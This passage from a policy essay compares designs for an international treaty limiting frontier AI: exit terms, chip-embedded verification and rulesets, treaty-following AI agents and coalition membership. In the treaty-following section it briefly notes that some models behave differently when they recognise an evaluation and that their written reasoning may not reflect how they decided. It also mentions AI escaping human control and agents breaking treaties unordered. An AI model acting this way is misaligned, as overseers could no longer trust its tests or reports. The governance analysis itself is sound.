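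Members can also leave at the end of the fifth year. The United States or China could refuse the new conditions and the extension, and let the treaty end without giving notice. Every five-year period includes at least one American presidential election, so the government that decides on renewal might not be the one that signed. Finke also warns that companies could spend the last months preparing for expiry and lobbying against an extension.

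Finke's cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving, but members voting on an extension would be considering a much weaker limit than the one they first accepted.

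### Why one design makes exit hard and the other makes it easy

Four months' notice is short compared with other treaties. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require more warning. The MIRI draft's 12 months is not unusual, since the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. Leaving is hard under the MIRI draft because of the loss of the chips rather than the notice period.

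The two designs guard against different dangers. Finke fears that an outsider will overtake the members, who could then protect themselves by leaving quickly. The MIRI team fears the departing member itself, because the coalition would include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. They disagree largely about whether a coalition can keep chips away from outsiders. If it can, an outsider is unlikely to overtake the members, and Finke would recommend no withdrawal clause.

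Exit terms also affect who joins. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a state unless some event forces it to leave. If it leaves, it loses 5 on easy terms, or 60 if it has to give up its chips.

| Chance of having to leave | Value of joining on easy terms | Value of joining on strict terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.25 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 7 | −4 |

The state would reject the strict terms if it thought the chance of having to leave was above about 14%. But once it had joined, the strict terms would be far better at keeping it in. It would leave under the easy terms whenever it stood to gain more than 5, but under the strict terms only if it stood to gain more than 60.

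The MIRI team replies that staying out would also hurt a state. A state that expected to lose 20 by refusing to join would accept strict terms even in the last row. This argument works well for countries that depend on the coalition for chips, but poorly for the United States and China, because without them there would be no coalition to shut them out. Either could insist on an exit much closer to Finke's.

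### Chips that keep enforcing the rules

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to leaving that they kept out of their draft. The United States and China could each install switches to permanently shut down the other's clusters. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Or manufacturers could design chips to stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licences.

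Aarne and Petrie propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small processor that monitors its work. Under a verification agreement between governments, the processor would only provide evidence of what the chip had done. Under a ruleset agreement, it would also block forbidden work, such as a large training run for a model that had not passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from a group of governments, and each version would expire after, say, three months.

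If the United States left a ruleset agreement, its existing chips would still block forbidden training runs after its legal duties ended. To carry out those runs, it would have to defeat the protections or make new chips without them, which would give other countries time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading chip production between countries so that no state or bloc could make unprotected chips alone. A ruleset would therefore make a sudden exit very difficult, although a state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually.

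Governments would still have to decide who could block a change to the rules. If every update needed all their signatures, a departing state could refuse to sign the next one, and everyone's chips would lock when the current version expired. Letting a single government extend the old version would prevent this, but a government could then publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones in its own data centres. If an extension needed two of three governments, those two could pressure the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which version they are running, though a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit.

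Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than a ruleset that restricts chips. If one state defeated the protections under a ruleset, its rivals' chips would keep obeying the rules while it built up a lead. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could respond at once, which would keep the cheat's lead small. But every member would still have many unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could turn into a very fast race.

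States would also have to trust hardware that a rival had helped to make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the protective cases for each other's chips, and that inspectors examine one in every 1,000 devices at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With only 100 tampered chips, the chance would be about 10%, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

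None of this is ready to use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop adequate protections against a capable government that feared getting caught, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Older chips would need refitting, which they think would take another year or two. Governments would also have to agree to install the system, and a government that refused to sign a treaty that was hard to leave would have little reason to build the same restriction into its chips.

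### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal puts the commitment in software. *Treaty-Following AI* is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A government's agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty it had chosen for them. Before acting, an agent would go through these steps:

1. It looks for parts of the treaty that its task or plan might breach.
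2. It considers how to interpret them and, if the text is unclear, checks other relevant law or rulings by the treaty's arbitrators.
3. It estimates the probability of a breach and refuses if that is higher than the treaty allows.

Suppose an official tells an agent to split a forbidden training run across ten data centres so that each part falls below the cap. The agent would have to work out whether the treaty counts the ten parts as one run. If it does, the agent would refuse.

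The main benefit of AI agents that refuse to violate treaties would be to make cheating harder to deny. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without an order, and other states couldn't tell whether anyone had given one. A human official might object, talk to a journalist or worry about prosecution, but such an agent probably wouldn't. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. If states could rely on one another's agents to refuse, they might also need fewer intrusive inspections.

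Understanding the law may be the easier part. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The entries received average to superior marks, some of them nearly perfect, but judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

It is harder to be sure that an agent will behave the same way in secret as in a test. Some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Each government would also need proof that its rival's agents still had the treaty built in. An agent might argue that the treaty binds only states. Negotiators could prevent this by naming the agents in the text and making each state responsible for what its agents do.

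A lawful departure would bypass all of these safeguards. An agent that followed a treaty faithfully would also follow its withdrawal clause, so the limits would no longer bind it once the notice period ended. The government could also give the work to people, or to agents without the restriction. Treaty-following agents could make cheating less common, but they would not stop a member from leaving.

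### Like-minded states or rivals?

A coalition can avoid a rival's departure by not admitting the rival. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access, with universal membership as a longer-term aim. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, supports Amodei's call for binding regulation but criticises this part of his plan.

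Ryan argues that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped human control, would threaten members and non-members alike. A coalition of friends could not inspect the places where much of the danger lay, and the states it left out would have little reason to obey rules they had not helped write. By contrast, governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as allies. Ryan adds that many developing countries are especially exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their computer networks are poorly defended, yet Amodei mentions them only as possible recipients of AI's benefits.

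The best reply is that rivals often cannot agree on inspections. Ryan raises this objection too, citing the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members spent a decade negotiating a verification system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan answers that governments should start designing AI inspections sooner. An early start would help with the technical problems, but it does not guarantee that a major power will accept the result.

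The MIRI Technical Governance Team defends incomplete membership differently, arguing that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", since a coalition that controls chipmaking and monitors large clusters could detect and disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. The team's coalition includes China, so its argument justifies going ahead without most countries, but not without China. A group of democracies would face a large outsider that has its own chip industry, and trying to disrupt projects there would risk war.

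A like-minded group would still have some advantages. States with similar aims are less likely to leave, and they could start testing models and developing inspection methods soon. If Chinese developers depend on following American ones as much as some estimates suggest, democracies could also slow down for a while without losing their lead. But they could not count on this for long. Years of chip restrictions might also make China more suspicious of a later invitation to join.

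Ryan would prefer a process in the UN General Assembly, leading to a body with broad membership that could restrict the most dangerous systems. This would give smaller states a say, but the United States has already rejected central control of AI. The MIRI draft includes both rivals, but other members can only recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore. With so little influence, those members would have less reason to save the treaty if one of the two founders left.

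For a limit on frontier AI, an agreement between the United States and China looks more useful than a group of democracies or a universal body without them. It could also start with smaller commitments. Scher and colleagues sketch one sequence in which the two countries begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then tell each other about large training runs, test inspection methods together, and only after that accept limits. If one left early, the other would have given up very little. But chips would keep spreading in the meantime, which would make later inspections harder.

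### Could a member weaken the treaty without leaving?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could loosen the rules. But the same requirement would let either of them block surprise inspections, the budget or the appointment of the inspectorate's head. The United States used this kind of veto to disable appeals at the World Trade Organization. The head could lower the training cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. A member that wanted a weaker treaty could therefore veto every reduction and wait for better algorithms to make the cap irrelevant, although the ban on research should slow the development of those algorithms.

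Negotiators could lower the risk by having inspections continue, and budgets and appointments renew, unless both countries agreed to stop them. Finke's treaty would be harder to protect this way, because a member could demand looser conditions in return for an extension.

The table sets the main designs against the ways in which a treaty can lose a member's cooperation.

| Design | Never joining | Cheating | Leaving | Weakening from within |
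|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Outsiders lose access to chips, but this has little force against the United States or China | Chip tracking, inspectors and intelligence agencies make it harder to hide | A year's notice and dismantling, which nobody could safely impose on a nuclear power | Either founder can block inspections, appointments and the budget |
| Finke's five-year treaty | An easy exit makes joining less risky | Mainly damages the cheat's reputation | Four months' warning, and the departing state keeps its chips | A member can demand looser conditions in return for an extension |
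| Rules built into chips | No effect on a state that makes its own chips | Very difficult, but a state that succeeds could gain a large lead | Existing chips stay limited, but new ones may not be | A government can refuse to sign stricter rules |
| Verification built into chips | No effect on a state that makes its own chips | Others find out quickly and can respond at once | The departing state can use its chips freely | Members can dispute what the chips should report |
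| Treaty-following agents | No effect | Harder to deny, if others can check the agents | No effect once the notice period ends | Members can press for looser interpretations |
| Coalition of democracies | China is outside from the start | Easier to check among allies, but the coalition cannot inspect China | Less likely, but very damaging if the United States goes | Members depend heavily on American support |
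| Broad body under the UN | Open to everyone, but the major powers may refuse | Needs inspections that rivals will accept | Survives most exits, but could not limit frontier AI without the United States or China | More governments have to agree before the rules can change |
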